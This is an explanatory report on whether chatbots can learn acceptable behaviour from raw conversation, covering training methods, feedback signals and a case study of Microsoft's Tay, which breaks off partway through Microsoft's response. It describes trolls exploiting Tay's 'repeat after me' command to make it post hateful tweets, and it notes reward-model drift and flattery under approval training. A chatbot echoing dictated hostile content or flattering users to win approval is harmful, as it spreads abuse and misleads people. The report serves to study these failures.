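# Can a chatbot learn acceptable behaviour from unsupervised interaction with people?

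## What the question asks, and what counts as supervision

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that developers fit to very large collections of text. Some of that text is conversation between people, and once a chatbot is in use, its exchanges with users provide more. Developers could in principle train on these conversations without picking out good examples, labelling bad ones or writing rules. The question is whether a system trained that way would come to behave acceptably. One camp holds that it would, given enough data, a large enough model and enough computing power, while the other holds that it would not do so reliably.

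The dispute is hard to settle partly because people use both of its main words loosely. One is "unsupervised", which in machine learning means learning from data without labels. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to chatbots trained on conversations from Twitter, Reddit and film subtitles. It adds that developers may then tune these models on smaller, curated datasets, so a chatbot with an "unsupervised" start may have had a fair amount of supervision before anyone talks to it. A UC San Diego lecture (2024) lists five kinds of learning, from supervised to unsupervised, and describes all of them as needing "some forms of supervision, or experience". Even plain word prediction is a borderline case, because nobody labels the text but each word serves as the correct answer for the words before it. Many researchers therefore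 prefer the term "self-supervised".

"Acceptable" is even harder to define. Dinan and colleagues call the notion of safety "ill-defined", since ideas of safe language differ between cultures and people and change over time. One of their examples is a chatbot that read out a news item declaring Santa Claus dead, which is harmless to an adult but not to a young child. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, raise a similar problem with "alignment", the usual word for making models act in line with human needs and values, because it is unclear whose needs and values should count. A workable standard is conversation that the people affected would not reasonably find abusive, hateful, manipulative or grossly out of place, though communities draw the line differently. A system can fail this standard by producing abuse unprompted, by agreeing with a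 user's hateful remark, or by giving bad advice to someone in danger, and Dinan and colleagues treat these as separate problems.

### How a conversational model learns

Suppose someone on a forum wrote "I failed my driving test again", and a stranger answered "maybe just take the bus forever lol".

Pretraining comes first and consists of next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the model gave "maybe" a probability of 0.02, the error is 3.9; once training has raised the probability to 0.2, the error is 1.6. This measure doesn't take into account whether the reply was kind. If the data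 also contains a sympathetic answer to a similar message, training makes that answer more likely too, and the model ends up giving some probability to both, depending on the context.

The product is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a strong base model, Llama 3.1 405B. It names George W. Bush, then rambles about governors, executive orders and calendar facts, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had further training, called post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

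Fine-tuning on dialogue uses the same arithmetic on a narrower set of texts, pairs of a message and a reply. The message serves as context, and only the tokens of the reply count towards the error. If the pairs come straight from the forum, the model becomes more likely to reply with the bus joke. If a paid writer supplied the reply instead ("Sorry, that's rotten. Which part went wrong?"), the model becomes more likely to reply that way. Whether fine-tuning a chatbot on conversations involves supervision therefore depends on where the replies came from.

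In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the message about the driving test, each reply gets a score, and training shifts the weights so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For mathematics, a program can often check the answer and supply the score. No such check exists for a joke at a stranger's expense, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies in place of a human judge. People choose between pairs of replies, and the reward model is usually trained so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. The predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If a sympathetic reply scores 0.8 and the bus joke scores −1.2, the reward model predicts that about 88% of judges would prefer the sympathetic reply.

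Lambert points out two differences from fine-tuning. The score applies to the whole reply rather than to each token, and low scores show the model what to avoid, whereas demonstrations only show it what to copy. He also warns that the score is at best a proxy for what people want, and that a model trained too hard on it will drift towards whatever scores well, even if people don't want it.

### A scale of supervision

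Each of these techniques can be more or less curated, depending on how much people have deliberately told the model about the behaviour they want. The possibilities, from least to most, are roughly as follows.

1. Imitation of raw conversations. Developers train the model to produce what the people in the records produced. The early chatbots DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot, which Dinan and colleagues cite, all began with large bodies of freely available talk.
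2. Implicit feedback, meaning evidence of approval or disapproval in what users do anyway. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used records of a public chatbot and marked its messages good or bad by what the user did next, for instance whether the user replied at all.
3. Explicit user feedback, a rating that a user gives on purpose. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and rank them.
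4. Filters and classifiers trained on labels. People label examples of toxic text, a classifier generalises from the labels, and developers use it to clean the training data or to block replies. Jurafsky and Martin report that such classifiers often flag harmless text in African American English, and that models trained on the filtered data are somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity.
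5. Paid demonstrations and rankings. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, annotators wrote roughly 13,000 demonstrations, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Ranked comparisons then went into a reward model.
6. Written principles. In constitutional AI, developers write a document about safety and harm. Jurafsky and Martin describe two uses for it: generating training data, and forming part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's first message.

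Filters, demonstrations, paid rankings and written principles are clearly curated, because somebody decided what the model should do and put that decision into a form training can use. Raw imitation is not curated in this way, but the boundary is not sharp, because somebody still chooses which forum to imitate and may choose one whose moderators have already deleted the worst posts. The main disagreement is over whether users' feedback counts as curated.

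Implicit feedback can be called unsupervised because users are just talking and nobody asks them to label anything, but researchers still have to decide which user behaviour counts as a sign of a good reply. Pang and colleagues found that this decision matters a great deal. For each candidate signal, they trained a classifier on the same conversations, then had the chatbot draft 20 replies at a time and send the one the classifier scored highest. Without a classifier, 17% of the chatbot's replies were controversial. The figure rose to 24.5% when the signal was that the user had replied, and fell to 8.5% when it was that the user had answered joyfully and in at least five words.

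Approval is also hard to infer from a user's reply. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted users' follow-up messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback, such as rephrasing the request or pointing out an error. A language model that searched whole conversations for feedback found only about 36% of the messages that human annotators had marked. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and when the researchers read these requests, they found users thanking the model for not refusing improper requests. Silence is no easier to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a response but does not copy it, and adds that some responses are more likely than others to draw any reaction.

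Developers can correct for this, but doing so adds supervision. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which concerns coding assistants, describes a language model that reads each user's reply and records whether the user approved and whether the user was being fair. If the assistant followed its instructions and the user complained anyway, the model records a negative mark and notes that the complaint was unreasonable. Judging fairness adds a second standard to the user's own, which makes it hard to see the result as raw interaction.

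Explicit ratings are hard to classify. A thumbs up is a deliberate judgement, much like a paid ranking, but nobody selected the person who gave it or handed them a guideline, and they may mean that they enjoyed the reply rather than that they found it acceptable. Pang and colleagues add that ordinary users may not want to rate replies, or may rate them unreliably. For any particular system, asking who decided what counted as good, and at which step, is therefore more informative than asking whether the training was supervised.

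### Three places where interaction can act

Conversation with people can affect a chatbot through its original training data, through updates after release, or through the text of the conversation in progress. The forum exchange about the driving test is part of the original data, so it and a huge number of other exchanges had their effect before anyone used the chatbot.

Updates after release use what users say to the finished product. If the chatbot makes the bus joke, the user laughs, and the company trains on that record, the change reaches everybody who uses the system afterwards. An adversarial user, one who deliberately tries to make a system misbehave or learn misbehaviour, can do lasting damage through these updates. An update can leave the language model itself unchanged. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, only the classifier that chose among the model's replies had learned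 from users.

The text of the current conversation affects a chatbot in another way. If a user spends ten messages joking about buses, the chatbot may well keep joking too, because its next reply depends on the whole conversation so far. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Jurafsky and Martin stress that it doesn't change the model's weights. When the conversation ends, the model loses whatever it picked up. A company can undo the effect by clearing the conversation, whereas undoing a bad weight update requires a rollback or retraining.

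Everyday descriptions of chatbots learning don't separate temporary changes from lasting ones. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that is the best-known example of the problem, as having "learned" to deny the Holocaust in the hours before it was withdrawn, but that word alone doesn't show whether the system had changed permanently. The distinction also blurs over time, because today's conversation can become part of next year's training data.

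### Measuring acceptability

Human judgement is the usual measure of acceptable behaviour, but it can depend on who is asked. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes an unusually thorough attempt to capture disagreement between groups that an average would hide, with 123 people each rating the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The paper flags 19 of the raters as unreliable, partly because of how long they took. All of the raters were based in the United States, as *GRASP* (2023) notes, so a rating of "safe" from this pool is good evidence of American opinion but weaker evidence of opinion elsewhere.

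Toxicity classifiers are cheaper and can score millions of messages. For years the standard one was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective scores a short text in isolation, which is a serious limitation for conversation. "I agree with you!", an example from Dinan and colleagues, gets the same score after a recipe as after a racist remark.

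The scores also change between versions of the model. Jigsaw retrained it without publishing a log of changes, and Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring one well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Toxicity figures from different years therefore can't be safely compared. Soon nobody will be able to rescore old material either, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of the service at 31 December 2026. Liu and colleagues' finding that praised requests were slightly more toxic depends on this same tool.

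Many developers now use a language model as the judge. Results seem to depend on the task. When Pang and colleagues compared such a model's answers with their own annotations, the two matched more than 90% of the time on simple questions, such as whether a reply was unfriendly, but agreed much less on which of two replies was better.

Incident reports, meaning press stories, users' complaints and companies' own accounts of what went wrong, can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But they don't show how common those failures are, since a screenshot of one appalling reply doesn't show how many ordinary replies the chatbot gave. Less striking failures, such as steady low-level flattery, may also go unreported for a long time.

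## The argument that raw interaction is not enough, and the argument that scale will do

Sceptics argue that nothing in training on raw interaction reliably steers a chatbot away from abuse, and that more data won't change this. They don't say that a chatbot trained this way will always be abusive. Their argument has five premises.

1. Imitation teaches a model what people say, which may differ from what they should say.
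2. Nothing in a raw record marks a rare remark as a wrong one.
3. The people who talk to a chatbot are not a fair sample of people in general, and some of them are hostile.
4. Users' approval, or their willingness to keep talking, is a different thing from acceptability.
5. A chatbot's output affects what people say to it next, and so affects its own future training data.

The premise about imitation follows almost directly from how error is measured in next-token prediction. The average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose that 30% of the replies to news of a failed driving test are jokes at the driver's expense. If we count only whether a reply is such a joke, a model that expects jokes 30% of the time has an average error of 0.61, while a kinder model that expects them 5% of the time has a higher average error of 0.93.

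Rarity is not a reliable sign that a remark is unacceptable, because remarks can be rare for many reasons. Insults may be common under political posts, while a kind comment on somebody's collection of bus tickets may appear once in a billion words. A developer who deleted everything unusual would delete the kind comment before the insults.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, point out that Tay easily took on the rhetoric of the people who sent it messages because it could not judge their credibility. Users can also teach a system something bad without meaning to. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, notes that a system may miss the nuance of a situation, or may learn from people who don't know that it is observing them.

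Approval is a poor substitute for acceptability mainly because it comes from the person typing. If a user enjoys a joke about an ethnic group, the members of that group are affected but cannot object. The chatbot also influences its own data, which makes this problem worse. Miller and colleagues describe learning systems as changing partly in response to people's reactions to their output. If crude jokes drive away users who dislike them, the users who like them supply the next round of data.

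### An invented example

Suppose that a company records conversations in which 90% of the messages come from ordinary users and 10% from hostile ones. Of the ordinary users' replies, 2% are offensive. Of the hostile users' replies, 40% are. These are invented figures, but they show what perfect imitation of the whole record would produce:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 1.8% + 4% = 5.8%

The hostile users write a tenth of the messages and account for more than two thirds of the offensive ones. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't lower the overall offensive share of 5.8%, but only helps the model match it more closely. An estimate of that share would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 replies to learn from, and by about 0.02 with a million. If half of the ordinary users left in disgust and all of the hostile ones stayed, hostile users would write 18% of the messages,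 and perfect imitation would raise the offensive share to 8.9%.

People who put their trust in scale have a good answer to this. The 5.8% is an average over two kinds of speaker, and a capable model doesn't treat every speaker as average, because it reads the context. Suppose the model has to continue one speaker's side of a conversation and has seen a single earlier message from that speaker. If the message was offensive, the chance that the speaker is hostile rises from 10% to 69%, and a perfect imitator would make the next reply offensive 28% of the time. After ten inoffensive messages in a row, the chance that the speaker is hostile falls below 0.1%, and the rate of offensive replies comes down to about 2%. (This assumes that each user's messages are otherwise independent of one another.)

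A model that reads context can therefore separate the two groups, but the record doesn't determine which group it should act like. A developer might decide that with one line at the top of the conversation, stating that the replies come from a considerate person. That line is a very short written principle, and it is also a curated training signal if the developer trains on it. Even if the developer only adds it to the conversation, it is a deliberate decision about behaviour that the raw data didn't supply.

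Acting like an ordinary user may not be good enough either. If each reply has a 2% chance of being offensive, a conversation with 20 replies has about a one in three chance of containing an offensive one. A larger model could do better by identifying and imitating the ordinary users who almost never offend anyone. But people often return abuse, so an accurate continuation of an abusive exchange may well be abusive. A model that uses context better could therefore become more abusive when a user is hostile.

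### The case for scale

The best-known argument for trusting in scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who works on reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the subject. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* counts the essay among the most influential touchstones in current AI research.

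Sutton argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, the knowledge researchers built into their programs helped at first and then held the field back. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go through search and learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later replaced most of their hand-designed features with neural networks.

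Manners seem to be another such case, since standards of politeness vary so much that Scherer thinks it would be exceptionally difficult to program them in advance. He adds that restraining a system's learning to keep out bad lessons may also keep out good ones. For example, a list of banned words can block a frank conversation about racism but let through a politely worded cruel remark. A system trained on billions of conversations might handle both better than any list.

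But in chess and Go the rules determine who won, so a computer can tell success from failure even when nobody can explain good strategy to it. In speech recognition the right answer is what the speaker actually said. Sutton doesn't discuss social behaviour, where people disagree about what counts as success. His essay supports letting a system learn manners instead of coding them by hand, but it leaves open whether the system can learn them without anyone indicating which manners are wanted. Learning from human ratings is a general method that benefits from more computing power, so a developer can accept the bitter lesson and still pay people to rate replies.

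Sutton does not favour imitation either. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he has predicted that large language models will one day look like a "momentary fixation". He presents an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind. They come close to accepting the sceptics' premise about imitation. They write that a system trained on human reasoning may inherit human errors, and that one trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. To get past such errors, they argue, a system has to act in the world and learn from what happens.

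Silver and Sutton propose "grounded rewards", which are scores based on the consequences of an action. For example, someone bakes a cake and reports whether it tasted good, instead of an expert judging the recipe in advance. Other possible signals include heart rate, exam results, sales and likes. Since no single signal captures what a user wants, they suggest two levels of learning. At the lower level, the system learns by trial and error to raise a score that a neural network computes from several signals. At the upper level, users' satisfaction adjusts the network, so a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of learning. For a user who wants to get fit, the score might at first combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user reports being miserable, the network changes how it combines them.

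Under this scheme, if the chatbot makes its joke about taking the bus forever and the user goes quiet or writes "wow, ok", the network might give the exchange a low score, making the joke less likely. Silver and Sutton suggest more generally that an agent could recognise when its behaviour causes concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change accordingly. They also think people could correct a badly chosen reward step by step, although they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

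Learning from users' reactions is a stronger approach than imitation, because the chatbot learns how its words affect people instead of copying whatever is common. It also differs from the claim that raw conversation is enough, because the overall goal is user satisfaction and so human judgement still directs the learning. That judgement belongs to whoever happens to be using the system, and a user who laughs at an ethnic joke shows no distress for the chatbot to detect. Trial and error also means that somebody has to receive a bad reply before the system can learn from it, which matters more when a frightened teenager is asking for help than when someone is asking how to bake a cake.

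### Norms that are already in the data

Another argument for scale does not depend on rewards. The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees with Silver and Sutton that systems should learn from events after training, but objects that an account built on reward leaves out one of the main ways people learn, which is from others through language. Records of conversation contain a lot of this teaching. When somebody makes a cruel remark, another person may object, the speaker may apologise, or the conversation may stop. What people said next could therefore already provide the labels that developers pay for.

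A model trained to predict text has to learn which remarks people tend to object to. Suppose that "that's not funny" follows a racist joke one time in five and a remark about the weather one time in 100,000. A model can't predict both frequencies well unless it distinguishes racist jokes from talk about the weather. With more data and capacity, it can make finer distinctions, such as between teasing a close friend and saying the same thing to a stranger. The next message often marks a remark as wrong, which considerably weakens the premise that nothing does.

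Conversations reflect many norms, some of which conflict. On a hostile forum, people may jeer at the person who complains about a slur, and a model trained on that forum learns to expect the jeering. When nobody objects to a remark, it is still unclear whether people approve of it. A larger model should be better at learning which norm prevails where, but it would need something more to rank the norms, such as an instruction to prefer the ones that the people affected would accept.

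People who think the norms are already present in raw interaction often point to children, who learn to behave without a labelled dataset. Loukides (2016), in *Learning from Tay*, uses the comparison more pessimistically, remarking that Tay's innocence, like that of any newborn child, didn't last long. The usual reply is that caregivers decide whom a small child spends time with, say "we don't talk to people like that", and praise a thank-you. These are deliberate signals about wanted behaviour, so in this report's terms a child's upbringing is partly curated.

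That reply is fair but incomplete. No parent corrects every remark, and most children hear plenty of bad language without adopting all of it. Children may need only modest correction, perhaps because they already care what other people think of them and will meet the same people again. A model trained to predict text has no obvious counterpart to either motive. The comparison suggests that a little selection can have a large effect on the right kind of learner, but it leaves open whether a language model is that kind.

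### Knowing a norm and following it

Much of the disagreement is about the difference between a model's ability to predict which remarks people would find unacceptable and its disposition to avoid making them. People can also have the ability without the disposition. A novelist needs to know what a bigot would say in order to write one, and an internet troll is effective only because he knows what will hurt.

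A model might give the bus joke a 20% chance of being the next reply, and an objection a 60% chance of following the joke. Training on more raw text can make both estimates more accurate. But the high chance of an objection doesn't lower the chance of the joke, so the model may go on producing the joke one time in five while correctly predicting that people will dislike it.

A developer could have the model draft several replies, predict how people would react to each, and send the one least likely to draw an objection. This is the scale side's best argument, because the method relies on what the model has already learned and would work better as models improve. Very little supervision might then be needed.

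A small amount of supervision can still have a large effect. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, which used a rule of roughly this kind, the choice of which user reaction to predict determined whether the chatbot became more or less controversial. Choosing the reply that draws the fewest objections also favours bland or flattering answers, and it ignores people outside the conversation unless the model predicts their reactions too.

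A system's knowledge of norms may be unreliable even when it doesn't learn from its users. Delphi was a program built to model people's moral judgements about everyday situations. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it met with public ridicule on release, but did less badly than Tay because it wasn't learning from its users in real time.

### What behaviour leaves open

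A model that predicts people perfectly might still not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem mathematically. They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour is the policy, π, so that

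p(R) = π

An observer sees a person's behaviour, π, and tries to work out their reward function, R. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely and can already predict everything the person will do. The task is still impossible without further assumptions, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, let p be a planner that produces π whatever R is.

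The stranger who replied "maybe just take the bus forever lol" might have been clumsily trying to comfort the driver, skilfully trying to hurt the driver, or joking out of habit with no particular aim. All three explanations fit the reply, and with suitable planners they could fit his words in every other conversation.

Guessing wrong can lead to a poor result. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on an earlier theorem, measure how poor by regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the result obtained. Whatever the observer decides to do on the person's behalf, the regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that is consistent with everything observed.

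Scientists often prefer the simplest of several competing explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that the principle doesn't help work out what a person wants from how they behave. Once a program reproduces the person's behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add that the person wants nothing, or that they want to do exactly what they do. Reversing both the person's aims and the way they pursue them also takes very little code. The explanation that someone pursues kind aims in an ordinary human way is therefore about as simple as the explanation that they pursue cruel aims in exactly the opposite way, and both predict the same behaviour.

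They also argue, less formally, that the explanation most of us would find reasonable is more complicated than these odd ones. It has to specify every human bias in detail, down to why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This step is open to challenge, because the reasonable explanation might be the shortest way of generating the behaviour, and similar reasoning would seem to prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. The mirror-image explanation is harder to dismiss, because it stays about as simple as the original even if the challenge succeeds.

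The theorem gives sceptics only limited support in the case of chatbots, because a chatbot that imitates people copies π and does not need to find R. If the people it copies behave well, and it copies them accurately in new situations, it will behave well too. The theorem applies more directly to systems that try to infer what users want from their reactions and then act on that inference.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result counts against one strong form of the scale argument, which holds that enough data would settle what people want without any added assumptions. Including objections and apologies in the data doesn't avoid the problem, because these are behaviour too. Anyone who reads "that was cruel" as a sincere complaint is assuming something about how the speaker's words relate to their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and present their result as an instance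 of the old philosophical point that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope, however, that a small set of assumptions would allow a system to infer the rest from data. They note that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A developer might supply similar assumptions without noticing, for example by treating a long reply as a sign of satisfaction.

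### Who holds which view

Miller and colleagues are the clearest sceptics. They hold that software which changes in response to its interactions always has the kind of weakness that users exploited in Tay, so its developers should expect trouble even if they can't predict which kind. They want developers to control the initial learning environment, recruit volunteers, filter more and submit to something like a university research ethics board. They don't object to all learning, and they praise Candid, a social platform whose software learned to score people's posts and held back those beyond a cut-off, so the public never saw anything the software had written.

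Microsoft drew a different lesson from the same failure. In a 2016 statement quoted by Mind Matters (2018), the company took responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, but said that AI systems learn from both positive and negative interactions and that progress requires interaction with "many people and often in public forums". Scherer's position is between the two. He thought a bot learning from Twitter would almost inevitably pick up racism, and he expected the law to give developers some duty to prevent this, but he sympathised with designers who couldn't write down every rule of acceptable behaviour.

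Others doubted that Tay was evidence about learning from users. Smerity argued in *TayAndYou* that Tay's training data was toxic before launch and that the bot may not have learned from its conversations at all. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) also set aside the theory that trolls had trained Tay to be racist, and focused on a feature they could exploit. In online discussions at the time, some people dismissed Tay as a parrot, too simple to show anything about more capable systems, while others thought it at least revealed something about the companies that build such systems.

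It is reasonable to object that Tay was too simple, but that objection doesn't apply to the 5.8%, which came from a perfect imitator. Sutton and Silver's work offers the best case for the claim that more raw conversation alone will be enough, yet they give that claim little support. Sutton looks beyond language models altogether, and both let human feedback control the reward.

### What each side predicts

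The two arguments lead to different expectations about systems that people can actually build and observe.

| Situation | If raw interaction is not enough | If scale will do |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model trained on the same kind of raw conversation | It recognises offence better, but still produces it when the context invites it | It recognises offence better and also produces less of it |
| A chatbot that keeps learning from the public | Hostile users can shift its behaviour, even when most users are ordinary | A capable enough model learns to discount hostile users |
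| Training on users' approval | The chatbot learns to please the person typing, through flattery if that works | Signs of discomfort correct such habits over time |
| A chatbot that behaves well | Somebody selected the data or the signal, perhaps without announcing it | Removing that selection would make little difference |

The sceptics' prediction about hidden selection can be tested only if it means that the chatbot would behave noticeably worse without the selection. Otherwise, a sceptic could point to selection after every success, because somebody always decides where the data comes from. People who trust in scale could also protect their view from refutation by answering every failure with a call for a larger model, unless they say in advance how large a model must be before its failures count against them.

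## Tay and XiaoIce: one company's two chatbots, 2014 to 2016

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. The common explanation is that Twitter users taught it to do so, but Microsoft disclosed so little about Tay's design that nobody outside the company can confirm this, and some of the evidence is against it. Microsoft's older chatbot XiaoIce is a useful comparison because it had been talking to people in China since May 2014 without a similar failure, and its designers later explained in detail how it worked.

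### What Microsoft released

Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a 19-year-old American girl and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's About page, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, Tay's primary source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Staff including improvisational comedians wrote further material. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* adds that Tay had prepared responses on some sensitive political subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police chokehold in 2014. Because people had selected its data and written some of its responses before the public sent it any messages, Tay was not a clean test of learning from interaction alone.

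Microsoft's slogan was that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. On the About page, the sentence ended "so the experience can be more personalized for you", according to a copy that a commenter posted on Product Hunt, a website for new products. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, Tay would track a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people.

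All of this describes remembering one person for use in later conversations with them. It doesn't imply that one user's remark would change what Tay wrote to another. But after things went wrong, Microsoft encouraged that broader reading by stating that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected the interactions some people were having with it.

### The first day

Tay went live on Wednesday 23 March. The blog Exploring Possibility Space reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on 4chan, a message board that allows anonymous posting. The first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board began at 11:00. For the next few hours, users there provoked the chatbot more or less at random and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody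 posted instructions and a demonstration on 4chan.

Shortly after midnight Tay signed off with a message about needing sleep. It had been posting for 16 hours and had sent more than 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, far too many for a team to check by hand. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that it had over 50,000 followers. Among other things, Tay had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust, blamed Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and abused a named game developer. Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and blocked some of the users who had prompted them.

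Even a thousand offensive tweets, which would have been plenty to fill the newspapers, would have made up only about 1% of the total.

A week later, on 30 March, Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during testing. It posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck asking people several times a second to slow down, until Microsoft took it offline again.

### Echo, retrieval or learning

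The offensive tweets could have come about in at least three ways, and only one of them involves learning from users.

When a user told Tay "repeat after me", it copied the user's words. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest had come from copying users. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, called the function a poorly conceived piece of programming. Such a function needs no machine learning. Exploring Possibility Space guesses that it was a hand-written rule left over from early development, and similar commands existed in chatbots of the 1990s.

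The same blog shows how tempting it was to believe that Tay had learned from trolls. Its author first wrote that text dictated to Tay entered its language system and resurfaced in later conversations, so that the trolls' words reinforced themselves. He then looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim.

Copying can't explain all of Tay's offensive replies, because some came without any such command. The Verge describes an unremarkable conversation in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay called Hitler the inventor of atheism. Tay also contradicted itself, calling feminism a cancer and saying it loved feminism within the same 15 hours.

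Retrieval would explain such replies fairly well. A retrieval chatbot stores many messages with the replies people once gave to them. When a new message arrives, it finds a similar one in the store and posts the reply to it. Given "I failed my driving test again", it might post a stranger's joke about taking the bus forever, word for word. A store filled by thousands of people will contain both praise and abuse of feminism, so a program that picks the best match will produce both.

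In the common story, Tay learned in the sense that what users wrote to it changed what it later wrote to other people. This could have happened through updates to the model's weights or, more simply, because Tay stored users' messages and reused them. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) called the word "learning" inappropriate for Tay, but also said that Microsoft had designed the system to incorporate text from its users. Both claims can be true if Tay stored and reused sentences without adjusting anything else.

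This mechanism exists. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose own chatbot became casually racist a day or two after he switched it on. He read the logs and traced its hostility towards Asians to one vitriolic user. He left the bot running, and after some months of other conversations it was much less racist but still occasionally made racist remarks. This is an anecdote from an online forum, but it fits how a system that matches the frequencies in its data should behave, because ordinary conversation dilutes the abuse without removing it.

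### The case against the common story

The machine learning researcher Stephen Merity, who writes as Smerity, disputed the common story. His main evidence was a witty-looking reply that he found duplicated one posted a month earlier. He claimed that most of the tweets that attracted attention, whether for intelligence or for offensiveness, were almost exact repeats of older text. If so, the offensive material was in Tay's data before launch, and Microsoft missed it when cleaning the data. He thought Microsoft should at least have removed anything that discussed Hitler.

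One matching pair is weak evidence for a claim about most of the notorious tweets, and he mainly invites readers to check the others themselves. He also admits he is speculating that the model was a recurrent neural network, which writes a reply one word at a time, like a chatbot that Google had trained on film subtitles. Near-copies are at least as consistent with a system that retrieves existing text. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, called it a search engine and denied that it was AI at all. Nobody has verified that comment, but it agrees with what Microsoft later published about XiaoIce.

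Smerity calls it "entirely possible" that Tay did no learning after release, which leaves open that it did some. A chatbot can repeat old and new text by the same method, so evidence that Tay copied doesn't show when it acquired the words. To find out, somebody would have to check whether the wording of the offensive tweets that no user dictated first appeared before 23 March or in messages that users sent that day.

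The timing also gives his view some support. Hostile users had been targeting Tay for nearly six hours before anyone found the "repeat after me" function, and Exploring Possibility Space found no sign that they had poisoned it by then. A system that learned quickly from its users should have been getting steadily worse. However, the blog had only the tweets that people had saved, so it may have missed a slow change. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned, since in many cases users had goaded it.

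Much of Tay's worst output probably came from copying users' messages, and much of the rest from old text in its data. Users may have taught Tay some of its behaviour, but the public evidence for this is weak.

### What Microsoft said, and what it left out

Microsoft at first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement quoted by DW. On 25 March Peter Lee, the company's head of research, gave a fuller account in a post called *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He apologised for the tweets and wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay. He said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this specific attack, in which a group of users exploited a vulnerability.

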